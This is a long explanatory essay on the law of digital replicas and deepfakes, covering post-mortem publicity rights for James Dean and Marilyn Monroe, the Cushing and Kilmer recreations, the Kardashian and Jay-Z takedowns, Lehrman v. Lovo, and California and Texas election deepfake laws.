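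CMG Worldwide, an agency that licenses the names and faces of dead celebrities, represented Dean's family. Its chief executive, Mark Roesler, saw "a whole new opportunity" for its other dead clients. The Associated Press' *James Dean revival spurs debate on raising the digital dead* (2020) reported that Travis Cloyd, who led work on the digital Dean, planned to offer it for more films, television and video games.

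Many actors hated the idea. Chris Evans, who played Captain America, suggested sarcastically that a computer might also paint a new Picasso or write some new John Lennon songs. Elijah Wood wrote, "NOPE. This shouldn't be a thing." Their objections were about art, but the union's objection about jobs also applied. Cloyd later conceded that such films would cost some actors work, though he predicted they would create a hundred technical jobs for each acting job lost. He also pointed out that a replica would promote the film at no extra cost.

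Not everyone thought the family's consent was enough. The Prindle Institute's *Resurrecting James Dean* accepts that relatives may reasonably live off an artist's existing work, but finds it harder to justify their agreeing to new work on the artist's behalf. Actors express their values partly through the roles they choose, and some people say Dean was a pacifist. Nobody can know what he would have thought of a Vietnam film, since he died a decade before American combat troops went there. An heir can judge whether a script is tasteful and the fee is fair, but has to guess whether the actor would have wanted the role.

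The producers of *Finding Jack* had hoped to release it on Veterans Day 2020 but eventually canceled it, according to *James Dean may be resurrected for a new film* (Dimitropoulos, 2021). By then Marcus Winslow, Dean's cousin and the trustee of his estate, had licensed Dean's likeness for *Back to Eden*, in which Dean returns to life, drives a Tesla and reads about himself on social media. Its makers planned to release it in 2022. Fox News' *James Dean reportedly appearing in new film* later relayed a BBC report that still described the film as upcoming and now said it would use generative AI.

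### Three states and three expiry dates

Dean grew up mostly in Indiana, worked in New York and was living in Los Angeles when he died on September 30, 1955. The laws of Indiana, New York and California differ widely on how long his family could control his likeness.

California's post-mortem right lasts seventy years, so Dean's ended on September 30, 2025. It would have ended in 2005, but the legislature extended the term from fifty years to seventy in 1999. Indiana's right lasts a hundred years, so Dean's lasts until September 30, 2055. Indiana passed its statute in 1994 and amended it in 2012 to clarify that it covers people who had died before it existed. New York's section 50-f protects only people who died on or after May 29, 2021, so it does not cover Dean.

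These dates mattered less to *Finding Jack* than headlines about the estate's permission suggested. In 2019, California and Indiana law both exempted films from the post-mortem right, so the producers probably could have put a digital Dean in the film without asking his family. Asking still made sense because approval reduced the risk of a lawsuit and allowed them to sell merchandise such as Dean T-shirts, which required consent.

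The family also could not license everything the filmmakers needed. Johanna Gibson, a professor of intellectual property law, noted in Queen Mary University of London's *Reanimating James Dean* that much of the intellectual property might not belong to the relatives. Warner Bros. released all three of Dean's major films, and anyone who copies footage from a film may need permission from its copyright owner.

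### Where Marilyn Monroe lived

American courts generally treat a post-mortem right as property and look to the law of the person's domicile, or permanent home, to decide whether heirs could inherit it. A dead celebrity's domicile can therefore decide the case. Someone may own houses in several states but has only one domicile at a time.

Marilyn Monroe died in August 1962 at her house in Los Angeles, but she also had an apartment in New York. Her will left most of her estate to her acting teacher, Lee Strasberg. Decades later, a company that had taken over the Strasberg interest was licensing her image, and the families of photographers who had worked with her wanted to sell the photographers' pictures of her without paying the company.

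In 2007 a federal judge in New York ruled for one of these families. The judge reasoned that Monroe could leave only property she owned when she died in 1962, and that no state involved in the case had recognized a post-mortem right by then. California's legislature responded within months. Section 3344.1 of the California Civil Code, as reprinted in the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 1836* (2024), now treats the right as having existed when the person died, even for deaths before 1985. It also lets the right pass under a general clause in a will covering any remaining property.

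The amendment could help the company only if Monroe had been a legal resident of California when she died. Her executor had told the tax authorities that she was a resident of New York, which spared the estate California inheritance tax. In *Milton H. Greene Archives, Inc. v. Marilyn Monroe LLC* (2012), the Ninth Circuit ruled that the company was bound by that position, which her representatives had maintained for about forty years, and could not switch to California once a valuable right depended on it. New York had no post-mortem right of publicity, so the company had no right to enforce.

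The Dean family would face the same difficulty if an opponent could show that Dean's permanent home was still in New York when he died. Indiana tries to avoid this problem by applying its statute to acts in Indiana wherever the celebrity lived. Washington State has a similar rule, and in 2014 the Ninth Circuit upheld it for sales of Jimi Hendrix merchandise within Washington, even though Hendrix's permanent home was in New York when he died. That precedent helps an estate stop poster sales in one state, but it gives much weaker support for controlling a film released nationally.

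### California closes the film exemption

California created a post-mortem likeness right in 1984, after the state's supreme court had held that heirs could not inherit the existing right. The new law exempted films, books, plays and other expressive works. The Ninth Circuit applied that exemption when it rejected a claim by Fred Astaire's widow, Robyn, against the makers of dance-lesson videos that included clips of his films.

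She and the Screen Actors Guild then sponsored a bill, SB 209, to remove the exemption. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1836 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2024), in June 1999 the sponsors added language aimed at works that altered a dead person's likeness with digital technology "now known or hereafter developed." The Motion Picture Association of America called the language too broad and asked for more study. The sponsors dropped it, and films stayed exempt for another twenty-five years.

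By 2024 the exemption was harder to defend. A media company had released an hour-long comedy special featuring an AI imitation of the late George Carlin, and his estate sued, partly over his right of publicity. The company settled within months and agreed to take the special down, so no court decided whether the exemption protected it. The committee cited that case and Dean's casting in its analysis of AB 1836, which SAG-AFTRA sponsored. The governor signed the bill on September 17, 2024, and it took effect at the start of 2025.

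AB 1836 keeps the general exemption for films but excludes digital replicas from it. Its definition of a replica, like the similar one New York adopted in 2025, includes a real performance that someone has materially altered. Anyone who "produces, distributes, or makes available" a digital replica in a film, television program or sound recording needs the rights holder's consent.

A violator owes $10,000 or the rights holder's actual damages, whichever is greater. This is a small sum for a studio unless the estate can show that it lost a large license fee. The older part of section 3344.1 also awards the defendant's profits "in any action brought under this section," along with attorney's fees for the winner. An estate could argue that those words cover replicas too, and a successful film's profits could far exceed the other damages. A studio would answer that the replica rule sets its own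 measure of damages and begins "Notwithstanding paragraph (1)," the paragraph that awards profits.

No one needs consent for news, parody, satire, criticism or scholarship, or for a fleeting appearance. The law also lets filmmakers portray the dead as themselves in documentary, historical or biographical works, even with some invention, unless they mean to pass the work off as an authentic recording and succeed. Dean's role as a soldier in *Finding Jack* would not have qualified. *Back to Eden* is a closer case because Dean plays a version of himself, which New York's 2020 law would have allowed, but its story of a reborn Dean in a Tesla is hard to call biographical.

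Opponents objected to how many people the law could reach. In CCIA's *Joint Letter for CA AB 1836 Oppose* (2024), technology companies and their allies asked legislators to distinguish between an AI system's developer, the business that deploys it, and the person who uses it, and to limit liability to uses that cause harm. The final text narrows the definition of a replica but does not distinguish between those roles, an omission that became awkward once people were making videos of dead celebrities with OpenAI's Sora. The argument for limiting liability to harmful uses is weaker, because an estate that can no longer refuse a role loses something even if the film flatters the actor.

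Dean's family could use AB 1836 for only the first nine months of 2025, because his protection under section 3344.1 expired seventy years after his death. A studio that releases a film with a digital Dean today doesn't need anyone's consent under that section. Copyright would still apply to any footage the studio copied, and it could face a false endorsement claim if its advertising implied that the estate approved.

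### Peter Cushing's promise

English law has no right of publicity, so celebrities there usually sue for passing off, which protects goodwill against misrepresentation. Rihanna won such a case over a Topshop T-shirt in 2015 because buyers were likely to think she had approved it, but the Court of Appeal said she had no general right to control her image. Performers do have statutory rights in recordings of their performances, and these can pass to their heirs.

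An English celebrity's heirs cannot easily rely on California's law. In *Cairns v. Franklin Mint Co.* (2002), the executors of Princess Diana's estate sued in California over plates, dolls and jewelry. They lost their publicity claim because the Ninth Circuit applied the law of her domicile, which recognized no post-mortem right of publicity.

Peter Cushing, the English actor who played Grand Moff Tarkin in *Star Wars* (1977), was terminally ill in August 1993 when he agreed to appear in a television film for Tyburn Film Productions, a company run by his friend Kevin Francis. Because he might not live to finish it, he let Tyburn complete his performance with doubles, old footage, computer-generated imagery or any process invented later. He also promised that if the film was never made, he would not let anyone else recreate him by those methods without Tyburn's consent, and that he would arrange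 for his executors to keep the promise. He died in 1994, and Tyburn never made the film.

In 2016 Cushing's executors gave the makers of *Rogue One: A Star Wars Story* permission to bring Tarkin back. Guy Henry played the part, and effects artists replaced his face with Cushing's. Tyburn had complained to Lucasfilm, the owner of *Star Wars*, before *Rogue One* was finished. Tyburn said it had spent about £250,000 on the television film and had lost the chance to be "first out of the gate" with a posthumous Cushing. It sued in 2021.

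Tyburn had a straightforward contract claim against the executors, and it settled with them. It also sued Cushing's former agent for inducing them to break the contract. Against Lucasfilm and its production company, Lunak, it claimed only unjust enrichment. Under English law, a defendant who is unjustly enriched at the claimant's expense must give back the benefit. Tyburn argued that it owned the first chance to "resurrect" Cushing, and that the filmmakers had taken the value of that chance from it.

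The Independent reported that the studio's barrister made a broader argument in the High Court. He said the film's makers had obtained the estate's consent but had not needed it, because they worked from their own copies of *Star Wars*, which Cushing had authorized. They may also have used other footage. Jenkins (2026), in *Help us UK Supreme Court, you're our only hope (for digital replicas)*, cites an account that the effects team studied hours of Cushing's horror films to get his legs and feet right. But studying footage is not necessarily copying it, and no court has ruled on the point.

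Two judges refused to dismiss Tyburn's claim, in December 2023 and September 2024, because the law of unjust enrichment was unsettled and a trial would establish the facts. The Court of Appeal reversed them on December 18, 2025, in *Lunak Heavy Industries (UK) Limited & Anor v Tyburn Film Productions Limited*. The court assumed that the filmmakers had gained something unjustly and asked only whether they had gained it at Tyburn's expense. It found nothing that had passed from Tyburn to the studio. Tyburn had a license to recreate Cushing for one television film and a contractual power to object to other recreations, but the studio used neither in making *Rogue One*. The studio got its permission from Cushing's estate, which at worst broke a promise by giving it.

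Tyburn also argued that the 1993 and 2016 agreements were linked transactions. The judges replied that the agreements were twenty-three years apart and that nobody in 1993 could have had the second in mind. They said the right claim against the studio would have been inducing a breach of contract, which Tyburn had not brought. Jenkins notes that Tyburn would probably have had to prove more about what the studio knew for that claim. The UK Supreme Court refused permission to appeal on May 6, 2026, according to its *Lunak Heavy Industries (UK) Ltd and another v Tyburn Film Productions Limited*. The refusal ended the claim against the filmmakers.

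The Court of Appeal referred in passing to "image rights" that had belonged to Cushing and now belonged to his estate. Nobody in the appeal disputed what those rights were, so the phrase is poor evidence that English law now recognises a right of publicity.

A comparable deal could have turned out differently in California. Under section 3344.1, the post-mortem right is property, and people can assign it by contract, "in whole or in part," during their lives. Had California law applied, Cushing could have transferred part of the right to Tyburn, which could then have sued a studio that used his likeness. England had no such property right, and Cushing's promise bound only the people who had made it or inherited the duty to keep it. Jenkins reports that the British government has since named digital replicas as a priority area for policy.

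### Val Kilmer's unfinished role

Unlike Dean, Val Kilmer accepted his role while he was alive, agreeing to play a priest in the historical drama *As Deep as the Grave*. He was too ill to film the part and died in 2025, so the filmmakers are recreating him with generative AI. His estate approved the project, received payment and supplied material, according to ABC News' *AI-generated Val Kilmer featured in new clip for upcoming film* (2026). The filmmakers released a three-minute clip in early December 2026 and expect to release the film in 2027.

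For productions under SAG-AFTRA contracts, the union's rules can require consent to recreate a dead actor even where the actor's home state gives heirs no right. The California committee wrote that the protections the union won in its 2023 strike apply only to the living. But the union's guidance, as quoted in Manila Bulletin's *An AI-rendered Val Kilmer will posthumously appear in a new film* (2026), requires producers who did not get a performer's consent before death to get it from an authorized representative or the union. The makers of *As Deep as the Grave* say they followed the union's rules.

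The A.V. Club's *Cinematic necromancers say AI Val Kilmer could be "an Avatar moment"* (2026) mocked the project and pointed out that the digital Kilmer is notably younger than Kilmer was when he died. Kilmer had agreed to play the priest himself, but his family had to decide whether he would have wanted a younger, computer-made version to do it. They had better evidence than Dean's relatives did, because in 2021 Kilmer, who had lost much of his voice to throat cancer, worked with the company Sonantic on an AI version of it.

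## Kim Kardashian and Jay-Z: parody and cloned voices removed through copyright

The people who altered Kim Kardashian's words and cloned Jay-Z's voice published the results on YouTube without asking anyone's permission, unlike the producers who approached the estates of James Dean and Peter Cushing. Two companies used copyright claims to have the videos removed, in 2019 and 2020. YouTube soon reversed one of the removals, but the other lasted.

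### A new script for a *Vogue* interview

In April 2019 *Vogue* published "73 Questions With Kim Kardashian West," an eleven-minute video in which Kardashian walks through her house and talks about paparazzi and motherhood, according to The Fashion Law's *How Do You Solve a Problem Like Deepfakes?*. The artists Bill Posters and Daniel Howe altered a scene of about a minute so that she seems to explain how she gets rich. In their version, as the law firm Gordon Feinblatt quotes it, she says, "I genuinely love the process of manipulating people online for money."

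The clip was part of *Spectre*, an installation about personal data and online influence that opened in Sheffield, England, that June. In companion videos, Mark Zuckerberg and other famous people praise an organization also called Spectre. Good Trouble's *Hail SPECTRE! Subvertising goes Deep-Fake* traces the name to an online persona of Aleksandr Kogan, the data scientist in the Cambridge Analytica scandal over Facebook users' data.

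Brandalism, an anti-advertising group that Posters co-founded, uploaded the Kardashian video to YouTube on May 29, according to Digital Trends. On June 12, YouTube told Posters by email that Condé Nast, which publishes *Vogue*, had asked it to block the video. YouTube blocked it in every country. Vice described the claim but did not print its wording, and Condé Nast declined to comment.

Gordon Feinblatt called this a takedown under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), the 1998 law that set up notice and takedown for copyright, but Vice reported that Condé Nast had used Content ID, YouTube's own system. Large rights holders give YouTube copies of their material, and software compares uploads with them. When it finds a match, the owner can block the video, collect its advertising revenue or just track its audience.

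In *Lenz v. Universal Music Corp.* (2015), a case over a home video of a toddler dancing to a Prince song, the Ninth Circuit held that a rights holder must consider fair use before sending a DMCA notice. Gordon Feinblatt doubted that Condé Nast had done this. But if the company used only Content ID, it may never have sent a DMCA notice, so this requirement may not have applied.

Posters told Vice he had expected British copyright law to protect satirical art. Britain has an exception for parody, caricature and pastiche, but he and Howe were not sure appealing to YouTube was worth the trouble. The video stayed up on Instagram and Twitter. A year later, Posters (2020) announced in *Synthetic Art* that Britain's national film archive had acquired all the video art from the project.

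### Jay-Z recites *Hamlet*

In April 2020, the anonymous creator of the YouTube channel Vocal Synthesis posted recordings in which a clone of Jay-Z's voice recites "To be, or not to be" and the lyrics of Billy Joel's "We Didn't Start the Fire." The channel labeled its clips as synthetic speech, according to Tech Brew's *Synthetic Jay-Z Audio Draws Roc Nation's Ire* (2020).

Highsnobiety reported that the creator had trained Tacotron 2, a text-to-speech model from Google, on Jay-Z's songs. This type of model uses recordings and their transcripts to learn how one person pronounces text. Given new text, it predicts a spectrogram, a chart of how strong the sound is at each frequency over time, and a second network turns the chart into audio. The program generates new sound rather than splicing together pieces of old recordings.

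Roc Nation, Jay-Z's entertainment company, filed copyright claims against both recordings. It gave an unusual reason: "This content unlawfully uses an AI to impersonate our client's voice" (Complex 2020, quoting a report by the writer Andy Baio). Techdirt's *Jay-Z Claims Copyright On Audio Deepfake Of Him Reciting Hamlet* says Roc Nation also alleged copyright infringement, and calls both claims highly questionable.

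YouTube took the recordings down and then put them back. According to The Morning Hustle, Google told The Verge, a technology news site, that the requests were "incomplete" and that it was waiting for more information. Two other clips, in which the cloned voice performs the Book of Genesis and an internet meme, stayed up throughout. Immerse's *Deepfake Tools of the Trade* reports that Google ultimately rejected Roc Nation's request.

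A DMCA notice has to identify the copyrighted work that someone has copied, and a complaint about impersonation doesn't do that. That may be what Google meant by "incomplete." Roc Nation would have struggled to name such a work. *Hamlet* is out of copyright, and the lyrics in the other clip were Joel's, so Joel's publisher had a better claim to that recording than Jay-Z did. The creator had presumably copied Jay-Z's songs to train the model, but a takedown notice covers what is on the website, and the songs were not in the clips.

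The Daily Dot thought this was the first time anyone had used a copyright claim to take down deepfake audio. The creator told Baio that he didn't see why imitating a celebrity with an AI model should be treated differently from doing an impression, and copyright law mostly treats the two the same way.

### Why complain about copyright

Copyright law has a fast complaint procedure that the right of publicity lacks. Websites usually remove a video when they receive a DMCA notice, before any dispute over the claim is resolved. The uploader can file a counter-notice, but the website then normally waits ten to fourteen business days before restoring the video, and the claimant can keep it offline by suing. A counter-notice must also include the uploader's name and address, which anonymous hobbyists may be reluctant to give. YouTube also closes channels that collect three copyright strikes.

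A celebrity like Kardashian can sue under her right of publicity, but Vice overstated that right when it wrote that she could use it to force a takedown. If she sued YouTube in California, Section 230 would probably block her claim, because the Ninth Circuit does not count state publicity rights as intellectual property under that statute.

Posters and Howe made their Zuckerberg video from a CBS News interview. CBS asked Instagram to remove it for unauthorized use of the CBSN trademark, but Instagram left it up. The choice of legal claim matters because trademark law, unlike copyright law, has no statutory takedown procedure.

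As with the pornographic face-swaps, though, the person in the video seldom owns the copyright. Condé Nast owned the interview, so it could have blocked the altered version without Kardashian's agreement, and she could not have sent a takedown notice herself if it had done nothing. Digital Trends described a worse case, in which the person who makes the deepfake also filmed the original footage and so owns the copyright.

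Henry Ajder, whose team at Deeptrace counted deepfakes that year, said the remedy seemed to be "available for the privileged few." Suzie Dunn, a legal academic at the University of Ottawa, told Vice that copyright did not address the central question of how much control people should have over the way others represent them online.

Copyright protects a recording of a person's voice but not the sound of the voice itself, just as it does not protect the shape of a face. Under Section 114(b) of the Copyright Act, the owner of a sound recording controls copies of its "actual sounds" but has no claim against someone who makes a new recording from scratch, however closely it imitates the original. This is why Bette Midler had to rely on publicity law when Ford's agency hired a singer to imitate her. The rule protects tribute bands and comedians who do impressions. In 2020, no court had decided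 whether it also covered recordings made by a computer trained on the original records.

### Four questions about fair use

The Kardashian video used someone else's copyrighted work, so Posters and Howe would have needed a fair use defense under American law. Under Section 107 of the Copyright Act, courts must consider the purpose and character of the use, the nature of the original, how much of it the defendant took, and the effect on the original's market.

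The artists would have had the most difficulty justifying the purpose of their borrowing. The leading case, *Campbell v. Acuff-Rose Music, Inc.* (1994), concerned a crude version of Roy Orbison's "Oh, Pretty Woman" by the rap group 2 Live Crew. The U.S. Supreme Court distinguished parody, which comments on the work it borrows from, from satire, which uses the work to comment on something else. A parodist has to imitate the original for the joke to work, but a satirist could often make the same point with other material and so has to justify the borrowing. The Court thought listeners could reasonably hear 2 Live Crew's song as a comment on the naivety of Orbison's.

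Techdirt's *Kim Kardashian Deep Fake Video Removed By Copyright Claim* (2019) called the video "fairly parodic," and Gordon Feinblatt called it clearly a parody. It is one in the ordinary sense, but to count as parody under copyright law, it has to target *Vogue*'s interview. In *The Zuckerberg Deepfake Heard Around The World*, Posters says the aim was to use AI to subvert the power of celebrity influencers and the "Digital Influence Industry." The artists made much the same point with Zuckerberg and footage from CBS, which suggests that they didn't need the *Vogue* interview.

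The artists' best answer would be that the interview is part of what they were criticizing. A friendly magazine video in a celebrity's home helps build the kind of influence the project is about, and the altered version has her say what the original leaves out, in the same relaxed setting. A judge could accept that argument, but it sounds more like one a lawyer would make than the explanation the artists gave.

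The Supreme Court made the question harder in *Andy Warhol Foundation v. Goldsmith* (2023). The foundation had licensed Andy Warhol's portrait of Prince, based on a photograph by Lynn Goldsmith, to Condé Nast for a magazine about him. The Court held that the purpose of that use favored Goldsmith, because her photograph could have served the same purpose, and that adding new meaning was not enough by itself. Posters and Howe have a stronger case than the foundation did, because their video and the *Vogue* interview serve different purposes.

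A more recent case shows that fair use can be easy to establish when the target is obvious. George Santos, a former congressman, sold personalized videos on the website Cameo. The talk-show host Jimmy Kimmel ordered several under false names and mocked them on television, and Santos sued for copyright infringement. According to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit's summary, the court dismissed the suit because Kimmel had used the videos for "criticism and commentary," even if his conduct was "deceptive and unkind." The Second Circuit affirmed the dismissal in September 2025. Goldman warns in *Copyright Lawsuit Over Cameo Videos Fails Due to Fair Use* that Santos was an unusually mockable plaintiff and that the result may not carry over to other cases. It applies only partly to Kardashian's, because Santos had made the videos himself, while Condé Nast owned the interview and the joke was mainly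 on Kardashian.

The purpose of the use also depends partly on whether the artists made money. They posted the clip for free, but *Big Dada / Public Faces* (Posters, 2019) lists a three-minute work that includes the Kardashian figure as an edition of three, which is how galleries usually sell video art. Sales would not weaken a fair use defense much, because the Court in *Campbell* refused to presume that commercial use is unfair, even though 2 Live Crew had sold about a quarter of a million records.

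The nature of the interview matters little. Copyright protects it somewhat less than a film drama because it was a published conversation with a real person, though *Vogue* staged and filmed it with care.

The amount taken was about one minute out of eleven. Condé Nast could reply that the artists kept nearly everything a viewer sees in that minute. But they had to keep much of it, because their video only works if Kardashian seems to be giving a real interview.

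The effect on the market favors them most. Joe Mullin, a policy analyst at EFF, told Vice it was "hard to imagine" that the video would reduce the value of the original. Nobody who wants to hear Kardashian on motherhood will watch the fake instead. Condé Nast could claim a lost license fee, but *Campbell* recognizes no market in licenses for criticism, because few owners would sell them.

The Court in *Campbell* also wrote, in a footnote, that satire needs less justification for its borrowing when there is little risk that it will replace the original. Under that footnote, Posters and Howe would probably win even if a judge called their video satire. YouTube therefore probably blocked a lawful video, at least under American law, and Condé Nast obtained the block with very little effort or expense.

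### If Kardashian had sued

In a publicity case, Kardashian would be suing over the use of her identity, so the question would be whether the artists were mocking her, not *Vogue*. They were certainly mocking her, or at least what she represents. The video could therefore count as parody in her case even if it counted as satire in a complaint by the magazine.

The artists would cite *Cardtoons v. Major League Baseball Players Association* (1996). Cardtoons made trading cards with caricatures of ballplayers under thinly disguised names, such as "Treasury Bonds" for Barry Bonds, and jokes about their salaries and egos. The players' union threatened to sue Cardtoons and its printer, and the printer backed out. Cardtoons then asked a federal court in Oklahoma to declare the cards lawful.

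The Tenth Circuit, which covers Oklahoma, found that the cards violated the state's publicity statute, which made no exception for parody, but held that the First Amendment protected them. The judges treated the cards as commentary on public figures and gave the cards full protection even though Cardtoons sold them for profit. They reasoned that the players would lose little, since stars would still play baseball and earn money from ordinary cards. Stars would also rarely agree to license jokes about themselves, so control over parodies would bring them little income and would mainly let them silence critics.

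That reasoning applies well to Kardashian, who was very unlikely to license a video about manipulating her fans. The artists would have an even easier case than Cardtoons on commercial use, since the YouTube clip was free and advertised nothing. A California judge might therefore dismiss her claim under section 3344 without considering the First Amendment.

The comparison is weakest on realism. Nobody could mistake a cartoon of "Treasury Bonds" for an official card, and each card carried a notice that it was an unlicensed parody. The Kardashian video, however, depends on looking real. If someone reposted it as a true confession, Kardashian might have a defamation or false light claim against that person. The artists face little risk of such a claim because their version is so absurd, praising a secret organization that shares its name with the villains in James Bond.

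Jay-Z would have a somewhat better publicity claim. A recital of *Hamlet* in his voice is funny but doesn't clearly comment on him. It also has him do what he is famous for, delivering words rhythmically, and courts counted that kind of portrayal against the makers of *Band Hero*. He would still have to show a commercial use or some other advantage to the creator, and free recordings labeled as synthetic offered little evidence of either.

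### Voices for sale in *Lehrman v. Lovo*

Five years later a federal judge in New York had to decide which laws protect a cloned voice when a company sells it. Paul Lehrman and Linnea Sage, successful but not famous New York voice actors, found customers on Fiverr, a website for freelance work. In 2019 a customer paid Sage $400 to record what he described as test scripts for radio advertisements, for internal use only. In 2020 another paid Lehrman $1,200 for recordings and promised to use them only for research. The actors later alleged that both customers worked for Lovo, a company that sells computer-generated narration by subscription.

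In 2023 the two listened to a podcast about the Hollywood strikes and heard a narrator who sounded exactly like Lehrman. They discovered that Lovo was selling clones of their voices under the names "Kyle Snow" and "Sally Coleman." When their lawyer complained, Lovo replied that it had permission and that sales were negligible. They sued in May 2024.

Lovo asked the court to dismiss the case, so the judge had to assume that the actors' allegations were true. In July 2025, the judge dismissed most of the federal claims and let the main state claims go ahead (Oetken, 2025, *Opinion and Order*).

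The copyright claim over the clones failed because of section 114(b). The actors alleged that Lovo's software made new recordings imitating the pitch, timbre, cadence and other qualities of their voices, not that it reproduced their original recordings. Oetken held that copyright does not cover such imitation, however advanced the technology. He left open whether a clone that exactly recreated an existing recording would infringe. His reasoning would also have defeated Roc Nation's complaint about Jay-Z's voice if it had reached a judge.

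Sage kept one copyright claim because Lovo had played part of her real recording next to the clone in a presentation to investors and had posted the presentation online, which is ordinary copying. The actors also claimed that Lovo infringed their copyrights by training its software on their recordings. That claim failed because they had never explained what training is or how it works, but the judge gave them permission to try again.

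The trademark claims are more relevant to celebrities. Oetken accepted that a voice can identify a person as a trademark identifies a company, even if the person isn't famous. But he thought Lehrman's and Sage's voices were mainly the product they sold, and trademark law protects signs of a product's source. He compared their case to one in which Babe Ruth's daughters failed to stop a baseball calendar because Ruth's pictures showed what was in the calendar, not who had made it. He also worried that, under their theory, the actors could sue a newcomer who naturally sounded like them, since a trademark plaintiff doesn't have to prove that the defendant meant to copy.

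Jay-Z would face the same objection over the *Hamlet* recording, where his voice was the content. He would have a stronger claim against a company that used the clone in a commercial, because listeners might think he had endorsed its product.

State law helped the actors much more. Lovo argued that sections 50 and 51 of New York's Civil Rights Law, the state's consent rule for advertising and trade, did not cover computer-made voices because the legislature had mentioned digital replicas only in section 50-f, which protects the dead. Oetken rejected this argument because New York's highest court had already said in Lindsay Lohan's case that a computer-made figure can be a "portrait," so the legislature did not need to repeat the point for the living. He saw no reason to read "voice" more narrowly than "picture." In a footnote, he also rejected the argument that federal copyright law overrides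 these claims.

Lovo's argument that the suit came too late was stronger. A plaintiff has one year to sue under section 51, normally counted from first publication, and Lovo had released the voices well before May 2023. But republication starts a new period. Oetken reasoned that a clone keeps producing new recordings, unlike an old photograph on a website, and refused to dismiss the claim at that stage. If other judges agree, a company that keeps selling someone's cloned voice will find it hard to argue that a suit is too late.

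The actors could also continue their claims for breach of contract, based on the Fiverr messages, and for deceiving consumers. Lovo had told subscribers they were getting full commercial rights to the voices. Oetken found this misleading because subscribers who used the clones commercially could themselves be liable under sections 50 and 51. The claims for fraud, unjust enrichment and conversion failed.

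The decision helps anyone whose voice a business has cloned, famous or not, but it helps someone in Jay-Z's position much less. Lovo sold the voices and did not raise a free-speech defense, while Vocal Synthesis would have raised one. Section 51 also does not cover newsworthy uses or matters of public interest.

Lehrman and Sage filed a new complaint on July 31, 2025, and Lovo moved to dismiss the revised claim about training, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World, a blog that follows AI copyright cases. Judge Oetken was due to hear the motion on June 16, 2026, but Lovo filed for Chapter 7 bankruptcy on May 27, according to the *Notice of Bankruptcy* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York. In a Chapter 7 bankruptcy, a trustee sells a company's assets to pay its creditors. The judge halted the case on May 28, before deciding whether training on the recordings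 infringed copyright.

Bloomberg Law's *Voice Actors' Suit Against Lovo Paused Amid AI Firm's Bankruptcy* (2026) reports that Lovo estimated its assets at $245,224 and its liabilities at $17,788. The voice actors had sued on behalf of everyone whose voice Lovo had used without permission, so there may be very little money to share if they win.

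## Politicians in altered videos: California's election laws

Jay-Z could have sued a company that put his cloned voice in a commercial. Politicians seldom have that option, because people who alter videos of them are usually trying to win votes or get laughs rather than sell something. California's section 3344 exempts political campaigns from its consent rule, and New York's courts do not treat political commentary as advertising or trade. In 1968 the comedian Pat Paulsen, who was running a joke campaign for president, asked a New York court to stop a company from selling posters of him. The judge refused because even a mock candidacy was a matter of public interest. A senator could probably win a publicity case over a fake product endorsement, but would probably lose one over a fake confession in a campaign video.

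Defamation law covers the fake confession if the maker knew it was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. But a lawsuit can take years, and damages are little use to a candidate who has already lost the election. American judges also very rarely order anyone to stop speaking before a trial. Legislators therefore wrote special rules for the weeks before a vote.

### Obama and Pelosi

In April 2018 BuzzFeed published a video in which Barack Obama appears to call President Trump "a total and complete dipshit." Partway through, the screen splits to show the comedian and director Jordan Peele speaking the lines. The makers had used FakeApp, the program that came out of the Reddit forum, and ordinary editing software to fit Peele's mouth movements to Obama's face. Peele, imitating Obama's voice, warns viewers to be careful about what they trust online. The demonstration depends on viewers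 believing the video for a few seconds before learning that it is fake.

In May 2019, a video of House Speaker Nancy Pelosi spread on Facebook. Someone had slowed a real speech to about three-quarters speed and corrected the pitch of her voice, which made her sound drunk. One copy drew more than two million views within days. YouTube removed the video, but Facebook left it up, attached fact-checks and showed it to fewer people. Every word was hers, and the edit didn't require machine learning, so the video was not a deepfake. But nothing in the video disclosed the edit, and the deception depended on viewers not noticing it.

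A parody falls somewhere between these two. Its maker expects viewers to get the joke from the exaggeration, though some won't. Whether a video deceives people depends as much on its context as on the footage, and the context can change when someone else posts it. Peele's video was a demonstration, for example, but it would become deceptive if someone cut it just before the screen split.

### AB 730, SB 751 and a federal bill

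In October 2019, California's governor signed AB 730, which replaced a rule about doctored campaign photographs with a broader one covering images, audio and video. The earlier rule forbade campaign material that superimposed a candidate's image on another picture, unless the material disclosed the change.

AB 730 applied during the 60 days before an election in which a candidate was on the ballot. It prohibited distributing "materially deceptive" media of the candidate with actual malice and with intent to injure the candidate's reputation or to deceive a voter into voting for or against the candidate. Actual malice, which public figures must prove in defamation cases, means knowing that something is false or recklessly disregarding whether it is. Media was materially deceptive only if it would look or sound authentic to a reasonable person and give that person a fundamentally different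 impression from the original.

A label was a complete defense. The words "This video has been manipulated" had to stay on screen throughout, in type at least as large as any other text in the video. Satire and parody were exempt even without a label. The candidate could ask for a court order, and judges had to give the case priority. The candidate could also seek damages but had to prove the violation by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than in most civil cases.

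AB 730 would not have applied to either of the two famous videos that preceded it. The Pelosi video probably met the law's definition, which did not require any particular technology, but it appeared in May of a year in which she was not up for election, so it fell outside the 60-day window. The Obama video would not have been covered because he was not running for office. The law was due to expire in 2023, and the legislature later extended it to January 1, 2027.

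Texas's SB 751, which took effect in September 2019, made it a crime to create a deepfake video and cause its publication within 30 days of an election, with intent to injure a candidate or influence the result. The maximum penalty was a year in jail and a $4,000 fine. The law had no exemption for labeled videos or satire. The definition of a deepfake video required an "intent to deceive," so a parodist had to rely on the prosecutor finding no such intent. The law did not cover audio recordings or people who only reposted someone else's video.

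In June 2019 Representative Yvette Clarke proposed the DEEPFAKES Accountability Act, whose labeling rules were not limited to elections. Anyone who made an "advanced technological false personation record" for online distribution would have had to embed a digital watermark in it. A video with sound would also have needed a written notice on screen throughout and a spoken explanation of what the maker had altered. The bill exempted parody shows and other settings in which a reasonable person would not be fooled. A maker who left out the label could have faced a civil penalty of up to $150,000, or prison if they intended, for example, to interfere in an election.

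Congress did not enact the bill or Clarke's later versions. An obvious weakness was that foreign propagandists would ignore the labeling requirement that honest people followed. A missing label is much easier to prove than malice, as the bill's supporters could argue, but a prosecutor would still have to find whoever left it out.

### Falwell's interview and Alvarez's medal

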